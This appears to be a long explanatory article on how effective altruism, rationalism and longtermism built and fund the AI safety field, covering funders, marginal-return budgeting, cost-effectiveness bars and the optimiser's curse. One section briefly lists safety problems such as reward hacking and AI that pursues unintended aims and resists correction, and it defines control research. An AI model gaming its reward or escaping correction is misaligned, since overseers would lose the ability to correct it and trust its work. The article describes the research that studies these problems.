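# Effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism in the funding of AI safety and AGI

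## The three movements and how they met over AI

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and of acting on the answer, as well as the movement of people who pursue it. The rationalist community is a network, at first mostly online, of people who want to reason better and who worry about advanced AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The three have separate origins, but their members overlap heavily. AI safety is research, policy and training work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Together, the three movements turned it from a concern of a few writers into a funded field, and a small group of donors from these circles still supplies most of its philanthropic money.

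### Effective altruism

Histories of effective altruism usually begin with an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) started from the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argued that distance makes no difference, so a neighbour's child ten yards away and a Bengali stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim on us. Nor does it matter that millions of other people could also help. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and a well-off person who buys new clothes instead does something wrong.

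The argument leaves open what kind of help donors should pay for. Eight friends in the finance industry faced this question when they tried, in their spare time, to choose charities for their own donations. They asked private foundations for advice, but the foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which researches charities and publishes its recommendations, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*.

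Meanwhile in Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord, inspired partly by Singer, decided to give away a large part of his income. In November 2009 he, his wife Bernadette Young and fellow philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can for people willing to pledge the same. Giving What We Can's *Our history* reports that 64 people joined within a year and together pledged $21 million. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours to advise people on careers as well as donations.

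The effective altruism movement got its name because the two Oxford groups wanted to pay staff, and so needed to incorporate together as a charity. They also needed a word for their members to replace the joke term "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted in early December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They meant the name for a legal entity that the public would never hear of, but within two years Singer was using the phrase "effective altruism" in a TED talk.

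Effective altruists worked on more than one cause from early on. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2017) compared the movement to science, as a method of inquiry without a fixed list of conclusions. He named extreme poverty, farm animal welfare and the risk of human extinction among its members' causes.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a blog and forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, launched in February 2009. His long series of essays, "the Sequences", gave readers a common vocabulary, much of it about Bayesian inference (the rule for revising how probable one thinks something is as evidence comes in) and cognitive biases (the regular errors that psychologists find in human judgement). Rationalists want to hold true beliefs and get better at achieving their goals. A second gathering place was the psychiatrist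 Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. The community has no clear boundary, and members argue about who belongs.

Yudkowsky was interested in AI before the forum existed. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and now based in Berkeley, California. "Singularity" was the futurists' word for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and events become hard to foresee. The institute's early research was on "friendly AI", or how to design such a machine to act in humanity's interests. From 2006 to 2012 it also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had started with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In 2012 a spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality, began teaching the community's reasoning techniques in workshops.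 MIRI's leaders have since become far more pessimistic. By 2024 they had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they shifted from technical research to policy and public communication.

### Longtermism

Philosophers cared about distant generations well before the term "longtermism" existed. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to Derek Parfit, who discussed the loss of future lives from human extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became a centre for the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

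For years the people who shared this concern used a clumsy phrase for themselves, "people interested in x-risk reduction". Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began to look for a better name, and in October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism". He first defined it as the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-run future. He later renamed that view "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for the milder claim that the long-term future is one key priority among others, partly because he expected the milder claim to find wide support and the strong one to meet resistance.

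MacAskill also had a philosophical reason for wanting a new word. People may want to reduce existential risk without caring much about the far future, because they think the danger is high this century and would kill people now alive. Others may care greatly about the far future but think extinction is the wrong problem to work on. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, puts faster economic and technological growth near the top of his priorities.

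### What AI safety work is, and why it looked like a job for charity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The fear that Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out is that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that people would then be unable to correct it. For a long time this was philosophy. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts, a paper of 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into five problems that engineers could work on:

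- **Negative side effects:** how to stop a system from wrecking other things on the way to its goal.
- **Reward hacking:** how to stop it from scoring well by a trick instead of doing the task.
- **Scalable oversight:** how people can supervise more work than they can check piece by piece.
- **Safe exploration:** how a system can try new actions without doing harm.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** how to keep it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training.

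Researchers now sort much of the technical work under three headings. Alignment means trying to give a system the right aims. Interpretability means trying to work out what goes on inside it. Control means restricting and monitoring a system so that it can do little damage even if its aims are bad. Others in the field test models for dangerous abilities or draft rules for governments and companies. A good deal of the money goes to field-building, which means training, fellowships and events that bring in newcomers.

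The companies that build AI are among the richest in the world, but Coefficient Giving (2025), the field's largest funder, argues that competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. A company that makes its models more capable benefits immediately and keeps most of the benefit, while the risks are uncertain, further off and fall largely on other people. Economists reason about pollution in the same way, but pollution is mostly a matter for governments, so the case for charity also depends on governments not funding AI safety. That was roughly true in the 2010s. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, had few fellow funders in AI safety when it opened in 2017, according to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers' farewell post. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes only in 2023.

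### Oxford, the Bay Area and a conference in Puerto Rico

The groups were in contact before they had their present names. In January 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a futurist discussion list, wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism". It compared giving to an AIDS foundation with less emotionally satisfying gifts that might achieve more, and cited work on the Singularity as the best example of the latter. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007. Nobody seems to know whether the Oxford voters who chose the name in 2011 took it from these sources or came up with it independently.

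The Wikipedia article *Effective altruism* dates the convergence to the second half of the 2000s, when charity evaluators, Oxford pledgers and futurists began to make contact. Geography helped, as the University of Oxford had both Bostrom's institute and Giving What We Can, while the San Francisco Bay Area had MIRI, many of LessWrong's readers and the technology industry. Effective altruists held their first summit in 2013. Speakers at their largest conference of 2015, in Mountain View, California, included MacAskill, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who had begun working on AI safety.

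In January of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, had brought AI researchers and people concerned with AI safety together in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes the meeting as a landmark. It produced an open letter on safe and beneficial AI and gave the subject a credibility among working researchers that MIRI alone had not achieved. The following year, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with early support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

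The history of that funder shows how an interest in poverty could lead to AI. According to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*, Singer's book on poverty, *The Life You Can Save*, inspired Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes what followed. GiveWell's staff began to ask what someone with billions of dollars should fund if they could choose any cause, and looked for problems that were important, neglected by others and open to progress. By 2013 they were studying global catastrophic risks. The joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and started to fund AI safety in 2015. Moskovitz and Tuna have continued to fund global health throughout.

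Other organisations moved further towards AI. 80,000 Hours, which began by advising on careers of every kind, announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well.

### Holding one view without the others

The three movements share much of their history, and some critics treat them as a single creed. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism belong to a "TESCREAL bundle" with transhumanism and three other futurist ideologies, and that the bundle has roots in the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their account. The overlap in people and organisations supports the claim that the movements share a milieu. It does not show that anyone who accepts one of the views must accept the rest, and many people hold some of the views but not others.

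A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity because the evidence for it is good is acting as an effective altruist, whatever she thinks about the far future. A LessWrong reader may want only to make better predictions, since rationalist techniques help people reach their goals but do not settle what those goals should be. A longtermist may ignore AI and work on preventing nuclear war. A person who thinks AGI is near and likely to kill everyone can want AI safety funded without sharing the ideas of any of the three movements, simply out of concern for their own children.

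In practice, people who hold one of these views often hold the others. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did an ethnographic study of the AI safety community, including its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings: close-knit networks, a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some danger of everyone coming to think alike. For someone seeking a grant, these social ties may matter more than the fact that the ideas are logically independent.

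### The main funders

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the small grants platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest donor in the field. Coefficient Giving took that name in November 2025. Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund asks part-time evaluators to judge applications and combines their judgements using a procedure called the S-process. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026 as the fund's second donor.

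The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It mainly advises wealthy people on where to give, but it also runs its own funds. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals with untried projects, until its managers closed it in August 2026. Its parent organisation replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. Funders use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

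Much of the closed fund's remaining money went into Lightcone Commons, a pooled scheme that Tallinn and Moskovitz both back. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, announced it in July 2026. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares, Scott Alexander, and Lowe Lundin, who heads the new Transformative AI Fund.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a big new donor with a different origin from the others. Manifund estimates that it could become the second-largest donor in 2026, although by November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

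## What maximising impact means and how it becomes a spending rule

Coefficient Giving describes its mission as helping others as much as it can with the resources it has. This is close to the textbook definition of effective altruism, but a grantmaker cannot use it alone to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on mosquito nets or AI researchers. To set a budget, a funder also needs a rule for dividing money and a unit for measuring good. Both depend on assumptions that are not part of the mission, and both are hard to apply to AI safety.

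### MacAskill's definition

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill defines effective altruism as an intellectual project of finding out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project of acting on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, counted impartially. He says he designed this definition to match what effective altruists already did and to be useful to people with many different moral views.

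The definition is non-normative, meaning it describes a project without imposing a duty on anyone. MacAskill differs here from Singer, who saw giving as an obligation. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including any requirement of sacrifice in the definition. Ordinary members were closer to Singer's view. Of 1,843 who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5% saw effective altruism as a duty and 37.7% as an opportunity. MacAskill still left duty out, partly because Giving What We Can had won more pledges by talking about opportunity.

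MacAskill's definition of effective altruism is also maximising, in a limited sense. A person can do more good by giving more or by giving more effectively, and the definition covers only the second. A millionaire who gives away a thousand dollars a year and chooses the recipient with great care satisfies it.

MacAskill uses "science-aligned" to mean that effective altruists rely on data, theoretical models and rigorous argument. Critics sometimes take the term to mean relying on randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign a treatment at random and compare the results. He calls that reading naive, because no trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. AI safety could hardly qualify as a cause under the narrower reading.

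Finally, the definition is tentatively impartial and welfarist. On MacAskill's condition, two possible worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and the same levels of wellbeing, even if different people have those levels. If Ana is at level 9 and Ben at level 4 in one world, and they trade places in the other, neither world is better. This rules out favouring one's compatriots, and MacAskill also excludes views that value art or biodiversity for their own sake. The condition leaves open whether levels of 9 and 4 are better than levels of 6 and 6, so an egalitarian can accept it. The definition is only tentative because MacAskill treats impartiality and welfarism as working assumptions, which he would revise if effective altruists came to think that the best way to do good lay outside them.

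Someone who maximises impartial wellbeing has no reason to stick to one problem. MacAskill calls this openness cause-neutrality, and it helps explain why people who first focused on malaria later funded AI research.

### How far it differs from utilitarianism

Critics such as John Gray and Giles Fraser have treated effective altruism as utilitarianism applied to charity. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. MacAskill disagrees with these critics for three reasons. Effective altruists need not accept the utilitarian duty to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more. They have a strong norm against the utilitarian view that any means are acceptable if they produce the best outcome. They may also care about equality or give priority to the worst off, whereas utilitarians equate the good with the sum of wellbeing.

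MacAskill's point about sacrifice is sound. His point about means is weaker, because his two-part definition sets no limit on them. Someone could satisfy it fully while breaking promises whenever that did more good. He finds the limit in the guiding principles that the Centre for Effective Altruism published alongside its own definition, and in the community's habits.

Effective altruism and utilitarianism differ in theory over maximising the sum of wellbeing, but the difference has little effect on a foundation's decisions. A foundation has already set its money aside, so its staff don't have to decide how much to sacrifice. Choosing between two lawful grants seldom violates anyone's rights. The staff still have to compare amounts of wellbeing, which is usually done by adding them up. MacAskill himself thinks effective altruists are unlikely to fight an injustice when another action would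 do more good overall. A funder can therefore reject utilitarianism as a personal morality and still spend much as a utilitarian would.

In the 2017 survey of members, 52.8% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and only 3.9% towards deontology, the family of views built on duties and rules. However, respondents chose whether to take part, and MacAskill met one who thought "utilitarianism" covered any moral theory with a utility function. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen notes that effective altruism is usually described in inherently maximising terms, yet many members back away from maximising. He suggests thinking of effective altruism as having different strengths, depending on how much maximising a person accepts.

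### Equal good from the last dollar

Suppose a foundation has $5 million for two health programmes. Each programme helps the people who are easiest to reach first, so every further million saves fewer lives than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. The numbers here are invented:

| | Malaria nets | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 200 lives | 140 lives |
| Second million | 160 lives | 100 lives |
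| Third million | 120 lives | 60 lives |
| Fourth million | 80 lives | 20 lives |

The foundation saves the most lives by picking the five highest numbers, which means giving $3 million to nets and $2 million to vaccination and saving 720 lives. Nets save more lives than vaccination in every row, but moving vaccination's second million to nets as a fourth would save 80 people and lose 100. The decision depends on marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, which can be low even for a programme with an excellent average. If the foundation could divide its money more finely, it would keep shifting dollars until the last one did the same amount of good in both programmes.

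The rule extends to any number of causes. Let G(x) be the good that x dollars do in a given cause, and G′(x) the good done by the last of those dollars. If the budget is fixed and every cause has diminishing returns, total good is greatest when G′(x) equals the same number, λ, in every cause that receives money. A cause whose first dollar would do less good than λ gets nothing.

λ depends on the budget. With a sixth million, the foundation in the example would fund the fourth million of nets, and the least effective million in its portfolio would save 80 lives instead of 100. A funder whose budget grows should therefore accept less impact from its last dollar.

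Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calls this way of working "marginalist". In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes, and sometimes between them. He argues that a marginalist funder stays open to applicants who know their field better than it does, because it supports whatever clears its threshold. He warns that funders with a grand strategy tend to treat grantees almost like subcontractors.

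Even so, Berger would rather have his staff create good options than weigh up marginal ones, because nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving has a bigger budget in 2026. Many of its best grants could not have appeared at first in a comparison like the table of nets and vaccines, because staff had to recruit a founder or practically build the organisation themselves. Once there was something to fund, the grant was far above the threshold.

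The equal-returns rule also fails for new organisations, because it needs diminishing returns. The first $100,000 given to a new institute may achieve almost nothing until a further $400,000 pays for a director and a team. A funder that looked only at the next dollar would never start funding the institute, so it has to compare whole projects.

Money may not be the scarcest resource either. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient Giving, reports that for each grantmaker the organisation doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If so, funders should equalise the good done per week of a grantmaker's time across AI grants, which can favour one large grant over ten small ones that do more good per dollar. Berger has not given up the older rule, though. He still sees more good opportunities than money to fund them, and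 some decisions in which more money for one fund means less for another.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A funder must decide which causes to consider before it has specific grants to compare. Effective altruists usually judge causes by three criteria, which Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* describes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially large donors.

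80,000 Hours turned these into quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where it calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay, sets out the units:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

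Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value the budget rule requires.

When a field spends $20 million a year, an extra $1 million increases its resources by 5%. If each 1% of extra resources solves 0.1% of the problem, the extra $1 million solves 0.5% of it. If the field grows to $2 billion a year, the same $1 million increases its resources by only 0.05% and, at the same tractability, solves 0.005% of the problem. For the extra $1 million to do as much good as before, importance or tractability would have to be 100 times higher.

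This example holds tractability fixed while the field grows, which is a guess about how returns change with funding. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation came to define solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, perhaps 10% or more where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. If that share never changes, going from $20 million to $40 million achieves as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. Some fields may work like that, but in others the early money is spent finding out what to do, and later money achieves more.

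*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, and AI safety offers some support for this view. Berger reports that by early 2025 more capable AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main obstacle had become a lack of money and people rather than a lack of useful research directions. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety that year. A field can thus become a better buy for a while even as it grows. But tractability would have to improve enormously to offset a hundredfold growth in spending, so donors who found AI safety attractive because almost nobody funded it should check whether their reason still holds.

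### Coefficient Giving's bar

A funder needs a unit of benefit to judge whether a grant does enough good per dollar. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which was roughly US output per person when the organisation adopted the framework. A grant that produces one unit for each dollar spent scores 1x.

Poorer people get more from a dollar. Coefficient Giving assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. That raise is $500 for someone living on $50,000 a year and $5 for someone living on $500, so a dollar does 100 times as much for the poorer person. Giving cash to people that poor therefore scores about 100x. Actual incomes give a similar figure. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* compared the average American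 income, a little over $34,000, with the roughly $290 a year of people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly. After about 10% in overheads, the money that doubles one American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 106 recipients.

Comparing health grants with grants that raise incomes requires an exchange rate between health and income. Studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra year of healthy life, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving values that extra year at 100,000 units. A health grant therefore scores 1,000x if it buys a year of healthy life for every $100, and 2,000x if it does so for every $50. Choosing a different figure from the studies' range would raise or lower the score of every health grant relative to every grant that raises incomes.

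The cost-effectiveness bar is the minimum score a grant must reach, and is used as an estimate of λ. Each possible result is weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of 30,000x is as good as a certain 3,000x. In one of Coefficient Giving's simplified examples, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. For the project to work, regulators must validate the scanner, use it in countries where lead paint is a serious danger, and then get lead out of the market. Staff estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities together. They expect the project to remove 0.16% of the world's lead burden, worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, and the grant scores around 6,500x.

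The bar has risen since 2015, when it stood at 100x on the reasoning that no grant should do less good than cash given to the very poor. GiveWell then found more charities that it rated at 5 to 15 times the value of cash, which suggested a bar nearer 1,000x. Open Philanthropy reviewed 33 of its grants in American policy and scientific research for which staff had made rough estimates. All 33 had cleared 100x, but only eight had reached 1,000x. By late 2023, with assets down and better opportunities available, the bar had risen to about 2,100x. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) lowered it slightly, to about 2,000x.

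Seven months later, Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health and wellbeing to about 1,000x in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026). The main reason, as in the table of nets and vaccines, was that it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors. If future donors will be rich enough to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives, it makes sense to pay for those now and leave the costlier ones to them. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. Another reason to spend sooner was that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that health charities have less to do.

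The same announcement shows how the equal-returns rule applies between two organisations. GiveWell had lowered its threshold in 2026 from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, and Coefficient Giving estimated that its own 1,000x bar equalled about 4.5 times that benchmark. GiveWell's last dollar therefore still did more good than Coefficient Giving's, so moving money to GiveWell increased the total good done. If the gap persists, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its bar or sending GiveWell more money.

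Such conversions are rough. In 2025, researchers at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the value of a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. That difference is larger than the cut in the bar. The scale can be used to separate a 6,500x proposal from a 100x one with some confidence, but it is little help in judging whether a grant scores 900x or 1,100x.

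### Why AI grants have no such score

Coefficient Giving applies this bar to global health and wellbeing, and a separate one to farm animals. The *Glossary of Terms* describes another method for grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Staff place each grant in one of five tiers, from tier 1, the best, to tier 5, the lowest they are willing to fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) offers the dollars committed as a "proxy" for how many exciting opportunities the organisation is finding, but gives no figure for the good done per dollar.

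An example with invented numbers shows why one would be hard to give. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, each with 30 healthy years ahead of them. At 100,000 units a year, preventing it is worth 24 thousand trillion units. A $10 million grant that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in a million then scores 2,400x, which is above the bar. If the reduction is one in a hundred million, the grant scores 24x and does less good than handing out cash. If it is one in ten thousand, the grant scores 240,000x and does more good than anything in global health. Nobody knows how to tell these cases apart. Counting the people who might live in later centuries would multiply all three scores.

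The case for the lead scanner also rests on guesses, but people can check them by seeing whether regulators adopt the device and having chemists measure the lead in paint before and after. No one will ever observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Coefficient Giving quotes GiveWell's general caution that estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to determine. That caution applies fully to grants meant to prevent catastrophes.

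So a funder cannot split its budget between malaria nets and AI research by computing a single λ for both. It has to choose the split some other way, and Coefficient Giving does so partly by giving rival worldviews separate shares. Within the AI share, staff can still apply a weaker form of the rule by funding tier 1 before tier 2 and stopping when the money or their own time runs out.

### Karnofsky's warning

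In September 2022 Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy with Berger, argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, he wrote, but they cannot define it or reliably measure it, and they disagree about it among themselves. Karnofsky had changed his mind, having long thought that critics should go after the community and leave its core ideas alone, because nobody could sensibly object to doing the most good possible.

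Some effective altruists think that the more people there are in the far future, the better. Others think roughly the opposite, because some of those lives might be dreadful. If both groups maximised without restraint, they would be enemies. Karnofsky also worried about honesty, because it is unclear whether utilitarianism forbids exaggerating to raise money for an excellent charity. Even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that it does, the other 20% could make the community unusually dishonest, which would give the honest majority less reason to stay honest.

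He did not think this had happened. He saw most effective altruists as moderate people with ordinary mixed values who took a useful job, gave generously and otherwise behaved much like anyone else. He thought their good sense, rather than the core ideas, protected them. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by a prominent effective altruist, collapsed, and Karnofsky said he would now write the reassuring part of the essay quite differently.

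One reader of the essay thought that the stronger pressures already favour moderation, since people want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid embarrassing the movement. The same reader suggested that confusion about the good also protects against extremes, because people who do not know what they should maximise will hedge their bets and avoid alienating others. This describes cautious people well, but the essay's warning is mostly about people who feel certain and so have no such reason to hedge.

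Others replied that lying and betrayal have bad consequences, so a competent maximiser would avoid them, and Karnofsky had criticised only maximising badly. But according to his essay, a correct goal can still do harm when a movement spreads it, because many of the people who adopt it will pursue it badly. One reader recalled that Parfit had gone further and argued that utilitarians might do best to forget that they had ever held the theory. Another, from operations research, recommended robust optimisation, which means picking the action whose worst result, across a set of plausible assumptions, is least bad.

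Grantmaking has a milder version of the same hazard, because a funder that maximises the unit will neglect whatever the unit omits. Coefficient Giving concedes that its models can overvalue what is easy to measure, and says that it also weighs expert advice and the quality of a grantee's leadership. This moderates the maximising rule in much the way Karnofsky recommended.

### The optimiser's curse

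A funder with the right goal and honest staff could still go wrong simply by choosing the option that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the top estimate is likely to be one that an error pushed up. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects a gain from an option worth nothing.

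The problem is worse when some estimates are more uncertain than others, as *The best cause will disappoint you* shows with a simulated charity evaluator. The evaluator compares 30 programmes whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and its errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives. The programme it ranks first typically looks about 50 lives better than it is. The simulation then makes half of the programmes "speculative", with errors four times as large and true effects no better on average. The evaluator now picks a speculative programme 93% of the time, and that choice is usually wrong. It would save nearly twice as many lives if it ignored the speculative programmes.

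Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking at the evidence. The estimate keeps a weight of

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

and the prior expectation gets the rest. For the well-evidenced programmes the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the speculative ones it is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²), or 0.2. A speculative programme must therefore look four times as good to draw level. With this correction the evaluator chooses correctly about 75% of the time.

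The result assumes that both kinds of programme have the same spread of true effects, so it does not prove that donors should prefer nets to AI safety. If the speculative programmes' true effects also varied four times as widely, their weight would be 0.8 and they would need no extra discount. People who fund AI safety believe something similar, namely that most projects achieve little and a few might matter more than anything in global health. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about this comparison because the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than that of cash transfers. Settling the question would require knowing the spread of true effects and the spread of errors in the estimates, and nobody has measured either for AI grants. Neglectedness may add to the problem, because few people have studied many of the causes that get little funding.

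GiveWell's defence is to mark down doubtful inputs before they enter its model, as it explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because no one has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. The researcher Noah Haber had proposed the blunter safeguard of ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results, but GiveWell thought this would correct twice for the same doubt. It also admitted that it cannot verify its adjustments, since the true effects are mostly unobservable. *The best cause will disappoint you* accepts this defence only in part, because GiveWell adjusts programmes one at a time, while the optimiser's curse comes from choosing among them.

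A reader of *How we plan to approach uncertainty* offered a different defence, arguing that a funder that only wants the right ranking can tolerate inflated scores as long as extreme true effects are more common than extreme errors. This condition may hold in global health, where some treatments cost a few dollars per person and others cost hundreds.

Inflated scores matter to a funder with a bar because they let weak grants through. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem with its early estimates. Programme officers made the calculations, generally for grants they already wanted to recommend, and often left out simple corrections such as diminishing returns. The threefold disagreement with GiveWell in 2025 could have a similar cause, although GiveWell's researchers may be too sceptical about policy work.

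Sorting AI grants into tiers does not avoid the optimiser's curse, which can affect anyone who ranks options with some error. *The best cause will disappoint you* points out that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds another way to be wrong. In a comment on that post, Berger agreed that Coefficient Giving has the problem too. He called it one reason he still likes to spread money across several worldviews instead of giving it all to the cause with the highest estimate.

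## How longtermism raises the value of reducing AI risk

Longtermists think human extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent future people from existing. It would kill the eight billion people alive today, but far more could otherwise be born in later centuries. Counting those future people therefore greatly raises the expected value of a grant that slightly lowers extinction risk. The size of the increase depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how a funder should treat small probabilities.

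### From a large future to strong longtermism

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean more than ten trillion fewer potential lives. Faster technological development would therefore allow more people to live, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades, while extinction would prevent settlement permanently. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

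In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculated that even without space travel, if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) applied this reasoning to budgets and careers. The paper defines strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money. The claim is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (from about a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future.

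Greaves and MacAskill's argument starts from how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people born each century, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the solar system would raise that to 10²⁷, and digital minds, if they can be conscious, would raise it further. They take 10²⁴ as their main estimate, but also test the argument on 10¹⁸ and on a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Because the estimates are expected values, a 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves them, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by about a hundred.

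They also assume that a person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives. Economists often discount future benefits, and even a small discount for time alone ruins the argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and 38% of the specialists in one survey favoured a zero rate.

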